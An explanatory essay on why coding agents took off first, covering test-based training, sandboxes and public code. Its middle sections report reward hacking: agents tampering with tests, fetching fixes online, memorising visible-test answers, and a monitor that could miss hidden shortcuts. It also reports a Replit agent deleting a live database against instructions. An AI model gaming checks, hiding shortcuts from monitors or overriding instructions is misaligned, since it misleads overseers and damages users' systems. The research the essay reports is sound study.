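A fix can pass every test and still be one that no maintainer would accept. In August 2025, METR measured how often this happens on 18 issues from two large public projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests that the maintainers had written for their own fixes. It passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and concluded that none could be merged as is.

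Four of the 15 changes passed all the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar conventions, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing change up to standard, about a third of the time the original fixes had taken. So even an agent that produced nothing mergeable could have saved maintainers much of the work, if they could quickly tell which changes were worth finishing.

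The sample was tiny, and the reviewers did not work on the projects themselves. METR addressed both weaknesses in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They also reviewed human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading. Some rejections were about style, but others were because the change broke other code or did not fix the issue.

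METR does not conclude that agents cannot pass review. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the problems, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Maintainers approved only 68% of the fixes that their own projects had once merged, which suggests that their judgement is also a noisy check, and it is far more expensive than running tests.

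The results fit Wei's law fairly well. If models become good at whatever a program can score, we would expect them to write working code with thin documentation. METR's comparison shows that test scores are a poor guide to how useful agents are, but it does not weaken the claim that tests made agents capable. Developers who also want agents to write readable code need a way to score readability, such as a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that a person or another model applies.

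### Learning to pass weak tests

Training strengthens any behavior that passes the tests, even if the code is wrong. Suppose an agent changes the shop's rule from "greater than 50" to "greater than 49". The tests check orders of 40, 50 and 60 euros, which all come out right, so the attempt scores 1 and receives the same +1.73 as a correct fix. But a customer who spends 49.50 euros now gets free delivery that the shop never promised. The agent may have made a mistake, or it may have learned in training that such shortcuts are rewarded. Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure.

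Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found many such gaps in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, from the web framework Django, a program had to supply a database password as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 AI-written fixes passed without converting it, although they would fail on a password stored as a number. To strengthen the tests, Yu and colleagues first added tests for nearby code that the original tests never ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong fixes that passed, and added tests to catch them. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 19.78% of these. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place.

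Those wrong fixes were not necessarily the result of cheating, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes agents that did cheat during training. They looked up the original fix online, searched the repository's history for hints and tampered with the tests. The team had removed later changes from the history and blocked network access where a task did not need it, but some shortcuts still worked. Attempts in which the agent retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

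The team then trained one model on test results alone and another with a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalised suspicious shortcuts. On three versions of SWE-bench, the unmonitored model passed the tests cleanly in 40.22% of attempts and with a shortcut in another 28.57%. The monitored model passed cleanly in 60.53% and with a shortcut in 0.56%. An ordinary benchmark would count both kinds of pass, so it would score the unmonitored model at about 69% and the monitored one at about 61%, even though the unmonitored model produced far fewer legitimate fixes. The monitor also did the final counting, so if a model had learned to hide its shortcuts from the monitor, they would be counted as clean passes.

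The risk grows with the size of the job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping the results, while a hidden test would require both at once. Nearly all agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. But in the more severe cases, the gap between visible and hidden scores widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines that only looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

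Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. Weaker models had larger gaps, and they may have been unable to make the features work together. Either way, a user can rely less on passing tests for a large program than for a small fix.

### Stronger checks

Better tests help with the problem of weak tests, but a test can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of how researchers judge AI-written fixes, reports that Yu and colleagues had to revise or delete new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required some detail of the original fix that another correct fix might not share. In training, a test like this teaches the model to avoid the correct fixes it rejects. In the example with eight attempts, such a fix gets −0.58.

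OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, others accept incomplete fixes, and some task descriptions are vague or misleading. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, so even a very high score is hard to interpret.

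Developers can look for such faults before training. The Qwen Team built an AI judge that inspects each task and discards those with unclear instructions or tests that do not match the instructions. It flagged some tasks whose descriptions were only a few words long and others whose tests required reproducing a spelling mistake from the original code. Faulty tasks were much more common among those that no attempt had solved, so some silent groups come from faulty tasks rather than hard ones. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

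Another approach is to teach the agent to write better tests. When an agent misunderstands a problem, its test often contains the same mistake as its fix, so the wrong fix passes. Mohsin and colleagues therefore had their agent submit a fix and a test together. The training software made damaged versions of the fix and rewarded the agent for each one its test caught. In the shop example, a damaged version might change "at least 50" back to "greater than 50". The reward for a correct fix was larger than all the other rewards combined, so the agent could never score higher by submitting a wrong fix with an excellent test.

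Reinforcement learning improved the agent's tests as well as the success rate shown in the table. On a fixed collection of right and wrong fixes, the tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, up from 73.0% before training. Training that rewarded only correct fixes produced about a third of that improvement. After training, only 41.7% of the fixes that the agent's tests accepted were correct, compared with 26.8% for the original model. This figure depends on how many wrong fixes the collection contained, but it is far too low for a user to rely on the tests alone.

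Tests check only particular cases, while a program verifier tries to prove that code meets its specification for every possible input. It would reject "greater than 49" even if nobody had thought of an order of 49.50 euros. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training with a verifier instead of tests raised a model's success rate on DafnyBench, a benchmark for verified programs, from 66.1% to 93.5%. The model also improved in a proof language that was not used in training. This gain is much bigger than most gains from training with tests, but the tasks are different, and most commercial software has no formal specification for a verifier to use. A verifier also can't determine whether gift cards should count towards the 50 euros.

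### When checking is harder than doing

The Qwen Team argues more broadly that the asymmetry in Wei's argument has reversed for coding agents. Models now produce complicated solutions easily, and checking them reliably has become the harder part. People cannot state everything they want in advance, so every check leaves something out, and the more a developer trains a model against a check, the better the model gets at exploiting the omission. On this view, the developer has to keep improving the check as the model improves.

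Wei accepts that some things are harder to check than to produce. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that someone proposes in one sentence could take years to evaluate. Some software is also hard to check. Tests can reveal faults in a program but can't prove that it has none, however many pass, which is why security holes survive in code that people have tested for years.

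The Qwen Team also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because a reviewer does not have to judge every possible program. She can send back one that is too tangled to follow and ask for something simpler. The standard for a training check is even lower, since it only has to favour better attempts over worse ones often enough. Its random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of tasks, but systematic errors are more dangerous because the model encounters the same gap repeatedly and can learn to exploit it.

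Wei's main reply is that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand. Checking someone else's code by reading it is tedious, but a good set of tests can check every later solution quickly. Programmers had written many such tests long before anyone trained an agent, because they needed them to avoid breaking their own programs. In a field without that habit, someone would have to build the checks specially and pay for them.

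### Ability and use

The argument from tests is a strong explanation of agents' ability. Models had learned from public code to continue a program plausibly, and tests let developers train them on the whole sequence of finding a fault, changing the code and trying the result. The argument also helps explain why agents can finish much longer tasks when a program can check the result. But it does not explain where the initial skill came from. DeepSWE's starting model could already solve 23% of the benchmark, and without those early successes the tests would have had little to reward.

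The argument is weaker as an explanation of why people use agents. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that training often relies on privileged information, meaning answers or tests that aren't available when someone uses the model. The tests for an old issue exist because a programmer has already fixed it. When the shop's next customer complains, the team has only its existing tests, which can show that a change has broken something else but not that it has resolved the complaint. Someone has to write a test for the new problem or judge the result in another way.

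People have also adopted AI for work that had no automatic test. Klarna used its assistant for most of its customer-service chats, although no program could confirm that the assistant had settled a dispute fairly. Copilot had been in general use for about two years when Pan and colleagues published their training environment in December 2024, so training on tests is unlikely to have first drawn programmers to AI.

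## A working environment that software can operate and reset

An agent needs a copy of the program, a way to change it and a way to start again before it can pass or fail the shop's delivery test. Karpathy calls an environment "resettable" if it lets the agent start again. Programmers had built such environments for themselves long before coding agents existed. Instructions, code and results are all text, which language models can read and write. Programmers can run nearly every tool by typing a command, and a command that fails usually returns a message about what went wrong. They can also undo almost any change to the files.

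Few offices work this way. An accountant may move between a spreadsheet, a scanned invoice, a bank's website and a phone call, and no single command would restore them all to how they were yesterday.

### One session in a sandbox

Suppose an agent takes on the shop's complaint about the order of exactly 50 euros. The session begins with a copy of the repository in a sandbox. The sandbox is often a container, which behaves like a separate computer but starts quickly because it shares the core of the host machine's operating system.

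The agent runs a command that searches every file for the word "delivery" and gets back a list of file names, line numbers and matching lines. One line compares the order total with a limit, which is set to 50 in a settings file. The agent writes a test for an order of exactly 50 euros and runs it. The output shows the expected charge (0.00), the actual charge (4.90) and the line where the test failed.

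The agent then tries a poor fix, lowering the limit in the settings file to 49.99. The new test passes, because 50 is greater than 49.99. But when the agent runs the full set of tests, one fails in a part of the program the agent never opened. That test expected the banner on the shop's home page to read "Free delivery from 50 euros" but got "Free delivery from 49.99 euros", because the banner uses the same setting. Since the failure message includes 49.99, the agent can trace the failure to its own edit without asking anyone.

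The agent runs another command, which compares the files with the last saved version and prints only the lines that differ. It then runs a command to restore the settings file. Next, it changes "greater than" to "at least" in the rule itself, all the tests pass, and it opens a pull request. If the attempt had gone wrong, the agent could have deleted the sandbox and started again without affecting customers.

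Tests account for much of the environment's usefulness, so this explanation overlaps with the previous one. *Coding Agents Arrived Before All Other AI Agents for One Specific Reason*, an article by MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, argues that feedback matters and that code being text explains little. A strategy document is text too, but no program returns an error when the strategy is bad. The article seems right about text, but a test result is only useful to an agent that can read it, act on it and undo mistakes, and the environment lets the agent do all three.

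### Why thousands of copies can run at once

A software project is a set of files, which computers can copy exactly and easily. A container holds a copy of these files and the other programs the project depends on, so it can run on any suitable machine without interfering with other copies. This let the DeepSWE and Qwen3-Coder teams run hundreds or even thousands of these sandboxes at once.

Training requires copies that are identical as well as cheap. The method that compares eight attempts at the same task is fair only if all eight start from the same state. If one sandbox already contained half the fix, training would reinforce whatever the agent happened to do there.

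When an agent works in a copy of the environment, users can discard its failed attempts. OpenAI's Codex runs each task in its own isolated environment, as the Gradient Institute describes, so the engineers who ran it four times on their broken animation could throw away the three failures. The online publisher Inkitt uses a similar arrangement for small, low-risk changes. According to InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026), its agents work in short-lived containers with restricted permissions and a limited number of retries, and a person must approve each change before it is merged.

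Someone still has to choose among the attempts, though. A team that runs 50 attempts without good tests has 50 changes to read.

### A command line made for models

The programmers' workplace did not suit agents perfectly at first. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 tasks from SWE-bench. It solved 11% of them with an ordinary Linux command line and 18% with a small set of commands the researchers had designed for it, though the average cost per solved task rose from $1.46 to $1.67. On the full benchmark, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the tasks, compared with a previous best of 3.8% from a system that looked up relevant files and wrote a fix without running anything.

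The design of the agent's commands greatly affected its success rate. Yang and colleagues' editing command checked each edit for basic errors, discarded it if it was invalid and showed the agent why. Without a special editing command, the success rate fell to 10.3%. Showing the agent a whole file instead of 100 lines at a time reduced it to 12.7%. The search command listed the matches if there were 50 or fewer and otherwise suggested a narrower search. Replacing it with one that showed matches one by one, as editors for people do, reduced the success rate to 12%. That was worse than having no special search command (15.7%), because the agent tended to look through every match until it ran out of money or room in its memory.

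Since the model was the same throughout, the experiment is good evidence that the environment affects what an agent can do. It also suggests that programmers' existing environment was not fully ready for agents but was easy to adapt. Yang and colleagues only had to add some text commands, without changing the model or the projects.

### Working through the screen

Most office software has buttons and menus instead of typed commands, but an agent can operate these through the screen, as a person does. The best-known test of this skill is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that each task starts from a saved copy of an entire simulated computer, including its open windows. The agent receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, and a script checks the final state. A desktop can therefore be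 reset too, although the saved copy is much larger than a code project.

When OSWorld appeared in 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). The best model's score was almost the same as SWE-agent's on SWE-bench that spring, but the two are far from equivalent because the median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, much less than a typical repair in an unfamiliar code project.

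Agents have since overtaken people on these short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for a corrected version of the benchmark. In August, it showed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% using only the screen, and the best system of any kind at 90.2%.

Agents do worse on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, receipts and a bank account. In June, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them, although the same model had scored 83.5% on the older benchmark. A later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33%. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%, but the leaderboard site Steel notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading, so the scores are not directly comparable.

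Using a screen no longer seems to be the main obstacle. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents handled individual clicks and commands well, but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and failed to check their results. Agents that work through text commands can make the same mistakes, so these scores don't measure how much harder a screen is to use than text commands.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving the same model the same tasks through different interfaces. They used 729 office and IT tasks on three business platforms. One agent operated a web browser, with access to screenshots and each page's underlying structure. Another had only a command line, from which it could send requests directly to the platform. A third used connectors, which are ready-made sets of operations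 such as listing or updating a record. The table gives success rates and the average cost per task.

| Model | Browser | Command line | Connectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

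Three of the four models succeeded about as often through the browser as through the command line, but using the browser cost two to six times as much. At each step in a browser, the model has to process a long description of the page, whereas a command returns a short piece of text. Bechard and colleagues work at ServiceNow, which sells one of the three platforms. Most of their tasks needed only a few requests.

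The browser worked better for a few tasks. In ServiceNow, an administrator can temporarily act as another user with two clicks in the browser. The command-line agent failed every task that required this. It found what looked like the right request, but the server reported success when nothing had changed, so the agent could not rely on the server's message.

Even programmers need a graphical interface for some of their work. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that tested a car maker's home page by using it. A confirmation message vanished soon after the agent clicked a button, and the menu covered the logo on a narrow screen. A coding agent then fixed both faults using the testing agent's report.

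By 2026, agents that worked through screens succeeded at short tasks nearly as often as agents that used commands, but they still cost much more to run. In 2024, when developers were building the first coding agents, screen-based agents were far behind on both success and cost. The command line therefore explains software's head start better than it explains any remaining lead.

### Tools that programmers built for themselves

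Haidar (2026) argues in *The Scaffolding Under the Speed* that coding agents benefit from tools that developers spent decades building to record, test and deploy their work, while other fields have captured less of their work in digital form. Git, which most repositories use to record changes, dates from 2005, and Docker, which made containers popular, from 2013. Programmers wanted to stop overwriting one another's work and to run the same program on different machines. Those problems had nothing to do with AI, so the tools cannot be a result of agents' success.

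Companies now use the same tools to control agents. *AI Adoption*, a guide for software organisations, recommends building on a team's existing testing, deployment and monitoring systems, which it describes as more important than the agents.

Not every software company has such tools in good condition. *The Velocity Paradox* contrasts companies founded in the AI era, which use common tools and have no old code to maintain, with established ones that must rebuild their code, tools and processes before agents can work at scale. If the explanation is right, agents should be more useful at the newer companies, even when both kinds employ equally good programmers. Comparing them would be a useful test because the profession is the same at both.

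### What the repository leaves out

Much of what engineers know is not written down. They agree on things in meetings, learn how a live system behaves by watching it fail, and remember why a colleague rejected the obvious solution years ago. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Ekrem (2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi to argue that the most valuable engineering knowledge, including intuition about a system and its unwritten conventions, is passed on only through apprenticeship and that AI coding tools cannot acquire it. Haidar also warns that AI-generated workflows can miss local and unspoken knowledge.

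But teams have started to write this knowledge down. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes teams that put instruction files such as AGENTS.md into the template for new repositories, so every new project starts with the same guidance for agents. Once the shop has decided that gift cards count towards the 50 euros, a developer can record that in one line of such a file for every later agent to read.

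Bechard and colleagues tested a similar idea by letting an agent keep its own notes from one task to the next. Its success rate rose by 5.3 percentage points on ERPNext, a less common business platform, and by 3.4 points on ServiceNow, where the average cost also fell by 44%. On GitLab, a platform already familiar to the model, the success rate rose by only 1.6 points and the average cost rose slightly. The researchers ran the tasks only once, in a fixed order, so these figures are rough.

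Most of the notes recorded pitfalls, such as an ERPNext setting that does the opposite of what its name suggests. An experienced employee would know this and might never think to mention it, so agents can recover some unwritten knowledge. The agent did so by experimenting in a sandbox, but experiments there could not show whether the shop's owner wants gift cards to count.

The agent could ask her. *OSWorld 2.0* includes a simulated user who knows facts missing from the files, and agents often guessed instead of asking. Where people keep the information also matters. In a small set of interviews in early 2026, the software company Atlassian found that information was less likely to influence the work the further it was from the tools engineers used. Writing things down therefore answers part of the objection. It works for stable conventions and past decisions, but much less well for decisions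 nobody has made yet, or for those a team made in a meeting and never recorded.

Live systems are a separate difficulty, because a sandbox contains the shop's code but not its customers or their orders. In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a company's live database against repeated instructions. Siddiqi (2026), in *The system around the code*, points out that Replit responded with ordinary engineering practice, separating the development environment from the live one so that an agent working in development could not reach live data. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Amazon's retail business had more outages caused by its own AI agents and now requires a senior engineer to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes.

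Developers can imitate some live systems inside the sandbox. Amazon's cloud division has released an emulator, a program that imitates many of its online services on a programmer's computer. According to the programmer Simon Willison, a large group of agents wrote it, saving 29,684 changes in the first three weeks. An emulator lets an agent test a change to a cloud service, but it cannot reproduce how a million real customers behave.

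### Building such an environment in other fields

Agents usually get access to business software through connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol. Connectors scored low in the table because their operations were too narrow. When Bechard and colleagues asked an agent to order an iPad Pro from a company catalogue, it found the item but its connector had no operation for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead. ServiceNow's connector offered 83 specialised operations, and agents completed at most 18.5% of the tasks. ERPNext's connector offered seven general operations, and agents using three of the models completed 56% to 63%. Giving agents a single operation that could send any request to the platform closed nearly the whole gap.

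This part of the programmers' environment therefore looks fairly easy to transfer, if software companies cooperate. Bechard and colleagues want software to accept direct requests for anything a person can do through the screen. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) goes further and argues that companies should redesign software for agents to call, instead of teaching agents to use products made for people.

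Developers build simulated offices where agents can practise, since access to a real office does not provide that. The one in *OSWorld 2.0* has 31 imitation websites, including email, banking and team chat, and new messages can arrive while the agent works. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields in resettable Windows and Linux sandboxes.

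These environments can save progress halfway through a task. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a training system in which an agent might update a business record and prepare a report, then fail to export it properly. The system restores the saved workspace and the agent's notes, then tries the export several times from that point, each time in a separate copy.

Simulated offices are hard to fill with realistic work. Companies rarely publish their workflows, which often involve sensitive data. Language models proposed tasks for *OSWorld 2.0*, but these tended to be shallow or to contain unrealistic documents, so a small group of trained people produced about 90% of the tasks by hand. For programming, public repositories already contained thousands of old issues that agents could practise on.

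People outside software can also adopt programmers' habits. *The hurdle was git, not the AI* (Vonk, 2026) retells an Anthropic customer story about ABC Legal, which delivers legal documents. Fifteen employees from departments such as finance and marketing, none of them software developers, each built a working agent within a week. The hard part was learning to copy a repository and open a pull request. Within a month the company had more than 50 agents. The agents' instructions were now in a repository, where a colleague could review a change before it took effect. Staff can reverse a bad edit to those instructions, but not the delivery of a document to the wrong person.

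An action that an agent can rehearse may still be hard to undo. An agent can practise refunds on an imitation payment system, and a company can sometimes recover a real refund that went to the wrong customer. The agent can also practise apologising to a simulated customer, but the real one may react differently and will remember a clumsy message. Even a small action can have effects outside the software. MindStudio gives the example of moving a meeting, which might notify five people and break a promise to a client. Moving the meeting back restores the calendar entry, but people will already have read the notification.

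For actions like these, the nearest equivalent of a pull request is a draft that a person approves before the agent sends it. This keeps mistakes from reaching people outside the office, but someone has to review every message. A programmer can let an agent make dozens of wrong changes in a sandbox and review only the last version, but an agent that negotiates with a supplier gets a real reply after each message and can't take back what it has already offered.

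## Public code as training material

An agent can practise in a sandbox only if it has tasks to practise on. In programming, much of the material for such tasks already existed, because open-source developers had spent decades working in public. Anyone may read, copy and change open-source software. Its developers often live in different countries and may never meet, so they write down much of what colleagues in an office would say aloud.

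If the online shop's program were open source, its repository page would hold the customer's complaint, the pull request that fixed it, the corrected line, the new test and the colleague's question about gift cards. These would be linked, so a reader could get from the complaint to the fix. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese models, calls GitHub a "rich and naturally structured source" of training data for this reason. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training coding agents on pull requests, estimates that about 300 million of them are public.

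AI developers train models to predict this record, as they do with any other text, and turn old bug fixes into exercises for reinforcement learning.

### What Codex showed in 2021

OpenAI's Codex provided the best early evidence that public code makes a model good at programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe the work in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They collected Python files from 54 million GitHub repositories, filtered out those that were probably machine-generated, and trained models on the remaining 159 gigabytes. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that they wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. For each problem, the model receives a function's name and a description of what the function should do, and a program runs an average of 7.7 tests on the model's code.

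Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt. A GPT-3 model of the same size, without the extra training on code, solved about 0%. GPT-J, a public model whose training text included 8% GitHub code, solved 11.4%. A smaller version of Codex, with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), did about as well as GPT-J.

Codex trained faster when it started from GPT-3, but the final result was no better. Its skill therefore seems to have come mainly from the code, including the English comments programmers leave in it.

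Codex also needed an enormous amount of material. Its training set contained hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than a programmer reads in a career, yet Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex. A field with only a modest amount of public material would have been at a serious disadvantage with such an inefficient method.

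### How much code a model needs

Comparing programming languages helps separate the effect of public code from that of tests, because researchers can grade the same problems automatically in every language. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) compares nine languages using four older models, including GPT-4o. The table gives the range of success rates on the paper's hardest set of problems.

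| Languages | Public GitHub repositories per language | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0–1% |

Python has about 20 times as many repositories as R, but the success ranges for the first two groups overlap widely. Success falls sharply only for Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages that were barely present in the models' training data. Models seem to need a certain minimum of public code, beyond which more code helps less. When Giagnorio and colleagues trained open models further on the little Gleam and MoonBit code they could find, success rose to about 15%, and their best method raised it above 25%. A small amount of training material can therefore help a lot if the model has already been trained on something similar.

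*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) is a more extreme test that uses languages people invented as curiosities, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python but no more than about 11% in any of the five unusual languages. Scarce code is only part of the reason, because these languages are also designed to be hard to program in.

Agents do far better when they can run their code, which can partly make up for a lack of examples. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, found that an agent running on GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of these languages. For Brainfuck, which has little public code, it often wrote a program in Python, which has a great deal, to generate the Brainfuck code. When the researchers prohibited this, it solved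 29 of the 80 problems instead of 79. That was still far more than the five that GPT-5.4 solved in the earlier study, where it received at most five rounds of error messages.

### From pull requests to exercises

A model can learn to predict code that nobody can run, but an exercise has to work, and most of the public record can't be turned into one that does. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its first reasoning model, describes how many pull requests remained after each stage of turning them into exercises.

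| Stage | Remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million | |
| Small, merged changes with tests and a linked issue | 4.87 million | 4.8% |
| Project builds and runs | 2.08 million | 42.8% |
| At least one test detects the repair | 745,452 | 35.8% |
| Exercise still works when rechecked | 265,617 | 35.6% |

The first filter removed by far the most pull requests. Microsoft AI kept a pull request only if the project's maintainers had merged it, it changed fewer than 15 files, including both code and tests, and it had a link to an issue. A model can then be given the issue as its task and graded with the tests. The shop's delivery fix would qualify if its repository were public.

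Next, an AI agent read each repository and wrote instructions for building a container to run it. This step eliminated more than half of the candidates. Old software often depends on other programs that have since changed or disappeared.

To find out whether the tests could be used to grade a repair, the company ran them on the old code and on the corrected code. It kept only pull requests with at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that failed on the old code and passed on the corrected code. A pull request that only tidied the code would usually have none, because tidying doesn't change how the program behaves.

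The last check ran in the company's training system. An empty answer had to fail and the original repair had to pass, several times in a row. Some exercises broke because this system had stricter limits on time, memory or internet access. Others had tests whose results changed from run to run, which would have rewarded the model at random.

About one pull request in 380 became an exercise, but that still produced 265,617 exercises from 94,044 repositories. That is nearly 60 times as many exercises as DeepSWE's developers used. Some exercises had descriptions as vague as "fix things", so another agent rewrote the weak descriptions.

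In 2021, Chen and colleagues built about 40,000 exercises from open-source projects by recording each function's inputs and outputs while a project's tests ran. Newer efforts are much larger. *SWE-Universe* started from 33.3 million pull requests and produced more than 700,000 tasks.

Microsoft AI's model scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro. The company did not train it to imitate any other company's model, so the score cannot come from copying a stronger model's repairs. It does come partly from training on invented tasks, which the company used alongside the real ones.

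### Why practice requires some skill

Even perfect exercises can't improve a model that never solves one. A model that solves an exercise 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.99⁸), compared with about 90% for a model that solves it 25% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). The weaker model would need about 230 attempts at each exercise to reach the same 90% chance.

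The average success rate can be misleading, though, because a model that always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 25% but learns nothing from any of them. Microsoft AI therefore measures each task separately. Its model makes 16 attempts at a task and continues to 128 only if between 5% and 80% of the first 16 succeed. The task counts towards training only if the success rate over all 128 attempts is between 10% and 80%. A task that the model solves 1% of the time would almost never qualify.

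Training on public code can bring a model into this range. Even Codex found at least one correct solution to about 70% of the HumanEval problems when it made 100 attempts at each.

Nobody knows exactly what large models learned from their training text, so it is hard to establish how much prior skill is enough. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by training tiny models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems that shared the same logic but had different settings, such as a zoo or a school. If simple problems in an unfamiliar setting made up 0.1% or less of the first phase of training, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on much harder problems. This result fits the pattern among programming languages, although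 tiny models and artificial problems are a weak guide to coding agents.

A model can also get its early successes from easier problems instead of a public record. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model route-finding puzzles that it never solved. Four training methods, including three meant to help when successes are rare, left its success rate at zero. Adding easier puzzles to the training eventually enabled it to solve the hard ones, but only if the easier puzzles required the same skill. Puzzles with only two branches taught the model to try two branches and give up.

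Developers can also reward useful steps. In *RLVP* (2026), an agent that fails to fix a bug still gets a bonus for running the tests and a penalty for destructive commands, so it can learn something even when every attempt fails. In *VH-GPO* (2026), a stronger model takes over from a failed attempt until the weaker model can finish the task by itself. This requires a stronger model that has already learned the skill somehow.

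### The records of law, medicine and finance

Other professions also have large written records. Courts publish judgments, medical journals publish case reports and listed companies publish accounts. Microsoft AI's code collection contains 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while its collection of PDF documents from the web, many of them technical or professional, contains about 3.65 trillion. This roughly twofold difference can hardly explain why agents took over so much more of the work in software.

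A common argument is that public texts in other fields are less useful for training because they are mostly finished products. A published contract does not include the client's instructions, the earlier drafts or the clauses the other side rejected. A model can learn from it what a contract looks like, but not how the lawyer arrived at it or whether it served the client well.

Public code also lacks many of the missing steps, so their absence matters less than this reply suggests. *daVinci-Dev* points out that a pull request shows which files a programmer changed but not how she found them or what she read first. Developers can supply the missing steps by having agents solve exercises and recording everything they do. In one experiment, a model trained to imitate a small set of recorded agent runs solved 38.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 46.4% if it had first been trained on pull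 requests. With a larger set of successful runs, training on pull requests first raised the success rate only from 56.6% to 58.2%. The larger set replaced most of the benefit of the pull requests, but the agent had produced those runs on exercises made from other pull requests, so the method still depended on the public record.

Grades are harder to replace in law and medicine, where public records show only the results of what people actually did. A court file can contain both sides' arguments and the decision, so it resembles a pull request more than a contract does. But a strong argument can lose because the facts are bad, and nobody can put a new argument to the same judge to see whether the outcome changes. A medical case report often ends with a diagnosis, so a developer can turn it into an exercise with a known answer. However, it contains results only for the examinations the doctors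 ordered, so if a model orders a different scan, someone has to make up the result. With a repository, a developer can run a repair that nobody has tried and see what it does.

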